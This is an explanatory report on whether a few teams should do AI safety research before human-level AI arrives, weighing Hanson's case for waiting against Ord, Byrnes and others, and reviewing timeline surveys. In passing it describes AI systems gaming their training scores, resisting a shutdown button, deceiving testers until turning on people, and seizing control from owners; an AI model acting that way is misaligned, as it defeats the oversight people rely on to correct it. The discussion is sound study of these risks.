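# Should a few research teams keep working on AI safety when no one knows when human-level AI will come?

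## What the question is and how it arose

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, above all by making it pursue the goals people intend. It mainly concerns human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and whatever more powerful systems follow. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Some people who think it is decades or a century away still want a few teams to keep working on its safety in the meantime. This is unusual, since most problems a century away get no full-time staff. People have debated the question since the 2000s, and AI has changed a great deal in that time.

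### Human-level AI and the aims of safety research

A chess program can beat every living player but cannot fill in a tax return. Human-level AI could do both, along with most of the desk work of accountants, engineers, lawyers and scientists. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both breadth and depth of skill, and proposes testing AI systems with the same sets of questions that psychologists give to people. AI systems at that time did not meet this standard because they had a narrower range of skills than educated adults, though they were far better at some tasks.

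*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" cannot be an exact threshold. People differ in schooling, culture and available tools, so the phrase has no fixed meaning, and human skill itself suits a fairly narrow range of tasks. This is a serious problem for a theory of intelligence, but it matters less for deciding when to begin safety research, where a rough threshold is enough. Still, two people who predict different dates may have different machines in mind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how researchers have shifted towards the term "transformative AI", partly because of this vagueness. The term usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever the system's level of intelligence.

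According to the same history, safety researchers want to prevent harm on the scale of human extinction or worse. Much of their work concerns alignment. An AI system is aligned with a person, a company or humanity if it behaves according to that party's values. Suppose engineers train an assistant by having people score its answers. The scores stand in for helpfulness, and a capable enough system could raise them more easily by fooling the scorers or seizing control of the scoring than by helping anyone. Researchers call this the outer alignment problem. Perfect scoring would still leave the inner alignment problem, which is that a system might behave well in training only because good behaviour gets it through training, and then pursue some other goal once deployed.

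One example of the early theoretical work is a puzzle about a machine that has a shutdown button and a numerical score for how good each outcome is. If shutdown scores low, the machine has reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, and if shutdown scores high, it has reason to behave so badly that someone must press it. Nate Soares and colleagues showed in a 2015 paper that Burden et al. describe that making the machine indifferent to shutdown does not help either, because it then does best by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

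Researchers can study that puzzle without any working AI, let alone a human-level one. Other research needs real systems. Interpretability researchers trace what the parts of a neural network compute, so they need a network to examine. Debate, a scheme in which two language models argue against each other before a human judge, requires models that can argue.

### Why the date matters

Some research is worth doing only if there is time for it to produce results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, has tried to develop a rigorous mathematics of how an AI relates to the world it is part of, which it calls embedded agency. Burden et al. point out that such mathematics takes a long time, and that it looks unlikely to be ready soon enough if present methods lead fairly directly to superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically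 every field. If there were fifty years to do the work, the same programme might be an excellent choice.

A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date when human-level AI arrives. Someone might give it a 10 per cent chance of coming by 2035 and a 50 per cent chance by 2070, with the rest spread over later dates or never. Waiting becomes more attractive as more of the probability falls on late dates, because researchers will understand the machines better by then and money saved now can pay for more work later. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "nearsightedness" to mean that people know less about what would help against a danger the further off it is. For example, an engineer writing safety rules for airliners in 1900 would not have known to cover cabin pressure.

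Waiting can also have option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. A funder who holds back a grant now can still give it to whichever approach looks best in ten years. Option value may also favour starting early, because a team that breaks up today may be impossible to reassemble later.

The argument against waiting is lead time, the years it takes to turn a small group into a field that can solve the problem and get its solutions used. If the lead time is twenty years and human-level AI is fifteen years off, waiting is already a mistake, whatever researchers might have learned in the meantime. Lead time is also the reason to distinguish direct work from field building. Direct work is research on the safety problem itself, such as the off-switch result. Field building means recruiting and training people and founding institutions so that more research can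 happen later. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives BlueDot Impact as an example of field building. BlueDot has a staff of seven, and its courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety, though many would presumably have done so without BlueDot.

The pattern of AI progress matters as well as the average date. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and the best-known defender of waiting, puts much weight on "lumpiness". *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) explains this as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than many small ones. Locomotives are an example of low lumpiness, since by Hanson's recollection the best engine of each period from about 1800 improved along a fairly smooth curve. The opposite extreme is a sudden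 takeoff, which Hanson and others call "foom", where one AI system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson showed that the chance of human-level AI coming soon depends heavily on whether it comes in one great jump or through many small steps. If the average wait is 200 years and the jump is equally likely in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 for next year and nearly 10 per cent for the next twenty years. If it comes through thousands of small steps, it might arrive between 180 and 220 years from now, and the chance of seeing it in the next twenty years is close to zero. People who agree on the average wait can therefore still disagree about whether anyone should start work this year.

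### Three questions in one

"Should a few research teams work on this now?" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether a given piece of work is better done now or later. The answer may depend on the work. Researchers may lose little by starting early on a general theorem about off switches, but they can't test a particular system's safeguards until someone builds the system.

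Another question is how large the effort should be. A person who thinks it is too early for a large effort can still want a core group of roughly ten to a hundred researchers who keep studying a problem before most people think it is time to work on it. Hanson, for example, would keep a dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, working on AI safety at any time. The number of teams is a separate choice, since fifty researchers could work in one institute under one director or in ten groups that pursue rival ideas.

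The last question is whether anyone can solve the problem with current technology. People easily confuse two claims about this. The weak claim is that later tools will make the work easier, as aerial photography let surveyors map countries faster and more cheaply than they could on foot. Burden et al. make a version of this claim when they suggest that safe, specialised AI services could help people design safe general-purpose systems. The strong claim is that nobody can finish the work without technology that does not exist yet, just as no astronomer could have mapped the far side of the Moon before a spacecraft flew round it.

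Few people defend the strong claim outright, though an example of Hanson's comes close. He told AI Impacts to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. His point was that a field should form only shortly before anyone has a use for it. But the example is persuasive largely because people in the year 1000 had no physics from which to learn what a nuclear weapon is, and no amount of work on nuclear war would have made up for that.

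If only the weak claim is true, early work takes more effort but is possible, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how soon the results may be needed. If the strong claim is true, early researchers can at best do preparatory work, and a large team will get no further than a small one. In either case, it matters a great deal which tool is missing. If it is an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous itself, people who wait for it will face the danger at about the same time as they get the remedy.

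### From a handful of people to thousands

Until 2000, the subject appeared only in novels and in the speculation of a few scientists. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the writer Vernor Vinge spread the idea in 1993. Neither founded a research programme on it.

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its original mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI only later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. A few rich donors, chiefly Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, paid for much of this early activity. Hanson and Yudkowsky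 wrote on the same blog in those years, and their disagreement there first shaped the debate over early work. Yudkowsky argued that the work had to be done before a sudden takeoff, because there would be no chance to act once it began. Hanson thought Yudkowsky overrated the odds of such a takeoff.

AI began to improve quickly at tasks such as recognising images after 2012, when better hardware let engineers train much larger neural networks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and found readers well outside the small institutes. OpenAI started in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. 80,000 Hours estimates that, despite this funding, only a few dozen people were working on AI safety full time in 2017.

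After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI became a subject of discussion among the general public and governments. The United Kingdom held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States and China were among the countries that signed a joint declaration there. That year, Burden et al. wrote that only hundreds of people worked on the most extreme risks, which they called an extreme shortfall. By 2025, 80,000 Hours counted more than a thousand. Its guide also cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. Some of those fellows will leave for other work, and these counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher, but thousands of people very probably now have some part in the research.

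### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. General news outlets covered the result within days, under headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several proof-checkers and reported the next day that every step was valid. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster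 of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

AI is also a widely used everyday product. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. It introduces agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf and can take on continuing responsibilities, whereas earlier chatbots answered one request at a time.

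Proofs of this kind show great depth in one field, but human-level AI also requires breadth, so people can accept all of these facts and still disagree about dates. Several premises of the older debate no longer hold, however. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the AI boom looked much like earlier ones. Few experts would now say it is certainly distant, though many still give a wide range of dates. Researchers in the 2000s had to reason about machines of unknown design, while researchers now can run experiments on systems that a billion people use, though nobody can be sure that human-level AI will work the same way. Some of the later tools expected under the weak claim have also arrived, at least for mathematics, but their usefulness for safety research has to be tested by experiment.

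In 2000, funders and researchers had to decide whether anyone should work on AI safety at all. Thousands of people now work in the field, so funders and researchers must decide how many should do research that will help if human-level AI comes within a few years, and how many should stay with slow programmes, such as MIRI's mathematics, that will help only if it takes decades to arrive.

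## Arguments for waiting and for keeping a few people at work

Robin Hanson expects AI to be a large part of the world economy one day, and thinks people will then be right to put a lot of effort into making it safe. He objects to making that effort long beforehand, but thinks a core group should be working on the problem at all times. He has made this argument several times since 2017, most fully in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts.

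### Hanson's reasons to wait

One reason to wait is that people will know more later. Hanson pointed out in 2019 that nobody knew what structure human-level AI would have, how firms would fit it into the economy or on what terms they would buy it. Researchers who start once those facts are known can work on the right problems.

Another reason to wait, according to Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), is that money invested now will buy far more analysis later than it buys today. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, a fund doubles in about 23 years and more than quadruples in 50, though rising salaries for researchers would offset part of the gain. Both reasons also apply to problems other than AI. Hanson treats waiting as the normal policy for any problem that has not yet appeared, and asks people who want to start early to show that AI is an exception.

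He also doubts that early researchers can achieve much, because useful safety work normally starts from a concrete design. Engineers who build a nuclear power station go through the plans and ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst, or if a strut broke at the same time. They can anticipate problems that nobody has seen this way, but they couldn't do it from a vague description of a power station.

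Most technologies also cause small accidents that their makers can learn from. A car crash is local and kills few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them. Hanson accepts that some dangers are better dealt with in advance. For example, two countries may do better to sign a treaty before either builds a certain weapon. He thinks the big question about AI is what fraction of its problems will be of this kind, and whether anyone can foresee them now. He is mostly sceptical that there are big problems that people must tackle before they see any sign of them.

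His example of people in the year 1000 preparing for nuclear war is part of this argument. He wants people to start a field when the time left roughly matches the time it takes to build, so whether to start now depends on when human-level AI will come. If a field takes twenty years to build and human-level AI is two centuries away, people who start now have ten times as long as they need, which he would call crazy, but if it is twenty years away, they should start today.

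By 2023 Hanson had moved the example to 1500, when people could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. A critic agreed in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that people in 1500 were similarly ignorant about control, but argued that they had no reason to expect that within a decade or two they would face a machine that could outthink a hundred geniuses and would probably wipe out humanity if people failed to control it.

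The case for waiting depends on people being able to control AI once it arrives, and Hanson thinks they already have most of the means. Firms, armies and governments are far more capable than any single person, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them in check most of the time. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army might seize it from its owners, but people have long experience of coups by human managers and generals. Owners have good reason to prevent coups because they would lose a great deal, and liability insurance could compensate bystanders. Hanson therefore sees little for outsiders to do decades in advance. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that this view is far too comfortable, because how hard it is to manage a group of humans is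 a poor guide to how hard it would be to manage something much more intelligent than any such group.

### A watch of ten to a hundred people

Hanson wants some people to keep asking whether it is time to work on a problem, even when it is still too early. They cannot answer without understanding the subject, which requires doing some work on it. He told AI Impacts that the right number of people is therefore "not zero at any time".

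He first suggested a dozen people or perhaps a hundred, then said later in the same conversation that even ten might be enough. They would think in general terms about what could go wrong and which designs might avoid it. The far larger job of fixing actual faults would wait until the systems existed. He was willing to go as high as a hundred partly for a reason unrelated to safety. AI safety researchers had pushed decision theory, the study of rational choice, in new directions when it was arguably stuck, and universities support plenty of topics on no better grounds. The range of ten to a hundred is one economist's sense of proportion, and he did not derive it from the amount of work that keeping watch involves.

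Hanson suggested two things the group should watch. Experts could list the problems that AI cannot yet handle and see how the list shrinks, and statisticians could track automation. He had studied ratings, covering twenty years, of how automated about 800 kinds of American job were. He found that 25 mundane variables predicted half of the variation and that the pattern had hardly changed. A break in the pattern might be a sign that AI was starting to matter. He admitted that such data track the effects AI is already having and leave out the extreme possibilities. Firms take years to adopt a new technology, so a laboratory could come close to human-level AI well before job statistics showed any sign of it.

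Outsiders also might not believe the alarm. Hanson repeated his proposal in a comment on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), a short essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Hanson wrote that a few people should track any problem that will eventually need work, so that they can tell everyone else when they see signs of it. He added that most researchers ask for more money for their own field, and that outsiders can't make a habit of believing them. But the people keeping watch will be researchers in the field, so a warning from them will sound like a request for money. Dai replied that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, could surely earn more elsewhere and was spending his own money on other people's research. That is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere researchers can still be wrong about when human-level AI will come.

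Hanson worries a good deal about false alarms. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that now is the time to colonise space. He fears that when someone finally has good reason to say so, listeners will dismiss them as one more enthusiast and wait too long. People have also warned for seventy years or more that robots are about to arrive. If a pipe holds, an engineer who said it would burst soon loses credibility, while one who said only that it could burst does not. But even if a hundred experts are careful to say only that something could happen, they can't stop a hundred thousand excited followers from saying that it will.

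This is more an argument against publicity than against research. Hanson said he was less concerned about the number of academics than about how much of people's altruistic thinking about the future goes to AI. He wanted somebody to write a book about the future with twenty chapters, one of them on AI. His evidence for the crying-wolf effect is an analogy. His example of a field whose experts behave well is computer security, but he said most firms ignore those experts even though they speak cautiously and are roughly right.

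### Why a sudden takeoff would change the answer

Hanson would drop much of this if he expected a sudden takeoff. In that scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to the basic design of its AI, and the better system then helps the team find further improvements. Within hours or months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at getting resources, whether by invention or theft. Courts, competitors and armies can no longer restrain it, so the outcome depends on whether the team started from a safe design. Since nobody can predict when a team will make such an improvement, Yudkowsky wanted the safety work done early.

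Hanson accepts this reasoning but disputes the probability. A sudden takeoff requires a team that starts out tiny to outpace everyone else, including all the other teams with AI. Machines could become much smarter than people, and soon, and an economy full of them could grow very fast, without any team doing this. Hanson thinks such a lead is improbable given how evenly most technologies have advanced. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he was puzzled that so many experts reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios but still call AI safety urgent.

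Dai had already offered four reasons for urgency that don't depend on one AI taking over. Human property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and machines, even if many machines compete with one another. Giving an AI the right values may make it more expensive to design and run, in which case safe systems might never catch up with unsafe ones that came first. AIs might take over the economy quickly in human terms, even if the change is slow by their standards. And they might become so persuasive that people can no longer trust their own beliefs, even if their property is safe.

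The points about property and persuasion explain why the outcome could be bad, but they don't by themselves show that the work has to start now. The points about cost and speed do matter for timing, since a safe design is of little use if everybody has already bought the unsafe one. Hanson answered that even if things change fast, waiting makes sense as long as people get enough warning and can move resources to the problem quickly enough.

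Another commenter on the essay used Hanson's own distinction to argue for early work. Suppose that a sudden takeoff and a gradual one are equally likely, and that a gradual one would produce enough evidence to attract ten times the funding. Then later donors will fund work on the gradual case, so today's donors should fund work on the sudden one. On this reasoning, early work can be worthwhile even if it helps only in futures where nobody gets a later chance, and its value depends on how likely those futures are.

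Hanson and his critics also disagree about whether the owners of a dangerous system would notice in time. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson objected that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to stop its early growth, since it becomes superintelligent only after growing. A commenter replied that the owners could fail without being outwitted. Developers in 2023 had no good measure of a model's dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt training when a model acquired them. Hanson answered that firms track their revenue in great detail and would soon see unhappy customers leaving. That would catch the taxi scheduler but, as the commenter pointed out, not a system that serves its customers well until it has taken control.

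### What people can learn in advance

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander answered an objection much like Hanson's. The objection was that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. Alexander replied that researchers could look for problems that affect whole classes of minds, whatever the details of their design, and that nobody in 2015 was trying to write a conscience for a machine of 2075.

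One such class is everything that learns from reward. Some patients with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press the button that stimulates them thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns by raising a score might likewise find a way to set the score directly, and then do nothing but store larger and larger numbers. Another class is everything that decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs. If a stranger promises such a machine a reward of a trillion, and the chance that he will keep his word is one in a billion, the machine values the offer at a thousand. He can raise that value by promising more. Most people ignore such offers, but in 2015 nobody had turned the way they do this into a rule that a machine could use. Alexander's last example was a machine that follows instructions literally and kills everyone when told to bring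 about world peace.

He compared this research to physics. Physicists learned from relativity that nothing can travel faster than light long before anyone could build a ship that came near that speed, so future engineers won't have to spend time discovering the limit.

This is a good answer to the example of the year 1000. Unlike people then, researchers in 2015 had theories of reward and rational choice that they could use to draw conclusions about machines nobody had built. Alexander was more than 95 per cent confident that AI would one day far surpass humans, but only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible. Listing general problems is also far from solving them. Hanson already wants ten to a hundred people to do this kind of abstract thinking, so the argument supports his core group but doesn't show that it should be larger.

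Alexander's other argument is a stronger objection to waiting, because it concerns failures that appear only at high capability. Rats respond to heroin much as people do, but animals never evolved a defence against it because until recently none could make it. An AI with roughly human abilities, told to make peace, might try diplomacy, and the same AI might choose force once it was sure of winning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Engineers who test the weaker system will see only the diplomacy. If such failures are common, waiting for concrete systems won't give researchers the knowledge Hanson expects, because the systems will look safe for as long as anyone can safely test them.

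Toby Ord is more hopeful about warnings. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he argued that people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but that if progress is gradual, they will later only have to look at what existing systems can do. He was discussing whether the United States and China might agree not to build superintelligence. A visible danger would help them reach that agreement even if nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe. It would help safety researchers less, because they also need to find a way to prevent the danger.

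### Ord's five effects

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the best time to work depends on the kind of work. He asked whether an hour of labour against an existential risk, which is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, is worth more now or later. He described one effect that favours delay and four that favour an early start.

One argument for waiting is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover afterwards that another danger was greater, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have wasted less effort by waiting.

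Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. The earlier people do this, the less work they waste. Ord counted his own essay as course setting. Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable. It also helps more when done early. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, and good management helps an organisation more when introduced early.

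Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Invested money might double in two or three decades. A movement that recruits members can grow by more than 10 per cent a year until it reaches most of the people likely to join. Ord thought one early hour spent building the movement could well produce a hundred hours later, but he also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

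Serial depth is the number of steps in a project that must be done in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Deep research may work the same way, and if it does, adding people late is a poor substitute for starting early.

Ord thought it quite plausible that, because of nearsightedness, specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He guessed that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. He concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leave more of the direct work for later decades.

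Ord offered no data for these figures, and they depend on his dates. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie at least 25 to 35 years ahead, and nearsightedness matters less as a danger gets closer. He also allowed for some early direct research to find out whether a danger is real, to win academic respectability for the subject, and to give donors and recruits something to support. Readers of the essay added that people who only talk about doing research tend to attract others who like to talk about it. They also argued that if AI might come in either ten or fifty years, and most safety research will happen after the first twenty, an early researcher does a much larger share of the work finished in time for the ten-year case.

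Ord's decade was over by January 2026, when Toby Tremlett drew attention to the essay again on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Tremlett asked whether effective altruists should have invested more in community growth over the past decade and less in research. One reader, Mjreard, hesitated to question "a pretty marked success", but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people and money had repeatedly moved away from its best sources of growth. Another reader, Clara Torres Latorre, replied that people who expect AI soon have more influence on the discussion than their views deserve.

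A few comments can't settle the matter, and nobody knows how the decade would have gone if effort had been divided differently. The comments were also about the effective altruism movement as a whole, not AI safety in particular. AI safety grew many times over during the decade while direct research continued, so growth and direct research were at least compatible.

### Whether later researchers can hurry

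Ord was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested that people need a head start of a couple of years at most. Much of the case for starting direct work decades early depends on serial depth. If money can buy quick results at the end, a core group has little to do beforehand except keep watch.

Hanson wrote in his exchange with Dai that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, and that AI safety doesn't seem to be an exception. On that view, ten people working for twenty years achieve as much as a hundred working for two. Another commenter, thinking of software, guessed that output is time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, matching ten people's twenty years of work in two years would take ten billion programmers. The formula shouldn't be taken literally, since it gives a lone programmer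 no output, but the two answers are enormously far apart. Hanson may be closer to right if the problem needs only one breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption, because many independent teams could look for it at once.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, argues in detail that researchers won't be able to hurry. He uses "endgame safety" to mean the work left until just before people are running AI that could escape their control, or even after that. Some of it can't happen sooner, since nobody can check a program line by line until it exists. Byrnes accepts that researchers will then know more about how human-level AI works and will probably have early versions to test. But he argues that this is no reason to save today's resources for them, because they will be much worse placed in other ways.

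He argues that they will have very little time, because if they delay, someone less careful will probably go ahead. New concepts can take years to work out and more years to win acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Researchers may also need elaborate tools, which they will have to build, test and debug. A laboratory can't hire hundreds of good people at once, because most candidates will need training. Even a researcher who watches an early system deceive people may not know how to stop it. She might only teach it to deceive without being caught, or she might learn that the whole design is wrong when it is too late to start again.

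The point about hiring also weakens Hanson's argument from savings. Dai noted in 2019 that AI safety was short of talent more than of money. A donor who saves for later will add to a fund that is already large, because clear warning signs will have attracted other donors by then. And a researcher who does other work for twenty years does not multiply the way invested money can. Hanson replied that it makes no difference whether one says "resources" or "talent", since there is nothing to debate unless there is something to reallocate. That is true, but talent is much harder to save for later than money.

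Dai also suggested that the safest approaches may depend on solving hard philosophical problems that could take a century, in which case there would be no time to spare even if human-level AI were far off. Hanson doubted that solving these problems would help much, because people would be able to do practical work once they saw the actual systems. A reader who strongly agreed with Byrnes thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, safety research would at some point have stopped making progress, but that researchers in 2023 were very far from that point.

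### Slow growth and the time it needs

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, spent most of July 2017 asking researchers questions like these and published his conclusions in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017). He found that very smart people confidently made claims that others thought absurd. By the end he was still unsure whether AI risk should be a high priority.

Some of what Kaufman heard supports Hanson's point about concrete designs. Machine-learning researchers were generally negative about MIRI's mathematics. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that people in AI safety were making mutually consistent deductions without testing them against the world, so nobody could tell whether they amounted to progress. Other researchers were trying to make existing systems safer, for instance by having a system learn its goals from people instead of following a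 formula written in advance. Kaufman thought this directly useful if human-level AI was near. If it was far off, he leaned towards thinking the same research would be easier later, with better hardware and less risk of studying the wrong thing. But he noted that making current systems safer is generally good machine-learning research in its own right. Where that is so, researchers lose much less by starting early than Hanson assumes.

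Kaufman thought most of the value of safety work in 2017 came from building the field, so that trained researchers and an accepted academic path would exist when people needed them. He also feared that machine-learning researchers, many of whom already disliked MIRI's work and Elon Musk's public warnings, might come to see safety as somebody else's concern. He could not say how many people should work on AI safety, but he favoured slow, consistent growth, with the people best suited to the field joining it.

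This kind of growth avoids both the publicity that Hanson dislikes and the last-minute hiring that Byrnes thinks impossible, but it is slow. A field of fifty people that grows by 20 per cent a year needs more than sixteen years to reach a thousand. Kaufman believed that human-level AI was still pretty far away, and his advice makes much less sense if it is close.

Hanson's argument also depends on his long timeline. Bergal, who interviewed him for AI Impacts in 2019, thought this timeline was the source of much of his disagreement with AI safety researchers, and one of his answers supports her view. When she described Christiano's plan to develop safety methods for systems much like those that existed then, Hanson said he had no objection to it, assuming such systems would reach human level within twenty years, but he thought that unlikely.

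Many people in the field now expect human-level AI in far less than twenty years. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a common view among them that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and that systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow. In 2019 Dai cited Christiano as someone who thought safety work was urgent even though he didn't consider a sudden takeoff very likely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now predicts AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. But Ord thinks that runaway self-improvement probably won't happen, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

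Progress could be very fast without being a sudden takeoff in Hanson's sense, because several companies might advance together and keep one another in check. His rule about when to build a field applies either way, since it depends on whether the time left is about as long as the time the field needs. If a field takes ten or twenty years to build, the work should have started long ago by Christiano's dates and should start about now by Ord's.

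## Forecasts and expert surveys of when human-level AI will come

Hanson says people should start a field when the time left until human-level AI is about as long as the field takes to build, so applying his rule requires an estimate of the time left. Published estimates differ by more than a century. Forecasters often use similar words for different events, and many have revised their estimates substantially since 2020.

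### What AI researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median expert gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series of surveys since then, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts has said that the 2024 results are coming soon, so people still cite the 2023 figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 replied.

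Some of these researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than human-level AI, because it includes physical work such as wiring a house. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and gave 10 per cent by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore how fast firms would adopt it.

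The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or they may still think about adoption. The occupations group had also just considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field.

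The 2047 estimate also depends partly on how the question was asked and how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance, and half gave the chance by a certain year. For the "every task" question, the first form gave a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally. They also had to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls.

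Critics have worried more about who replied, since only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives good reasons to think this did not distort the results much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected the "every task" milestone 11 years earlier than others did, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

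### Panels, safety researchers and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to its panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and to "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The questions were about AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to what "human-level AI" means in this report.

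The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. News reports tend to quote the 2050 figure without the condition. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and an even chance by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians across different people don't multiply exactly.

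Question wording has also caused problems in the Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys. In 2025 the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first reported as the probability of the scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that it corrected the report after readers objected. One of the objections, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes a worse case from the institute's 2023 work on human extinction. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of other rare events, the median was 750,000 times smaller.

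AI safety researchers expect human-level AI much sooner. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines and resource allocation* polled 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2033, and none gave a date later than 2045. Their definition was stricter than the panel's, since the AI had to be able to take over more than 90 per cent of all roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Several said they would have given earlier dates for desk work alone.

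The dates differ largely because the surveys asked different people. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of AI safety or be invited to that meeting. One commenter on the results guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. The broader panel has the opposite weakness, since many of its members study the economy or policy and don't build AI systems.

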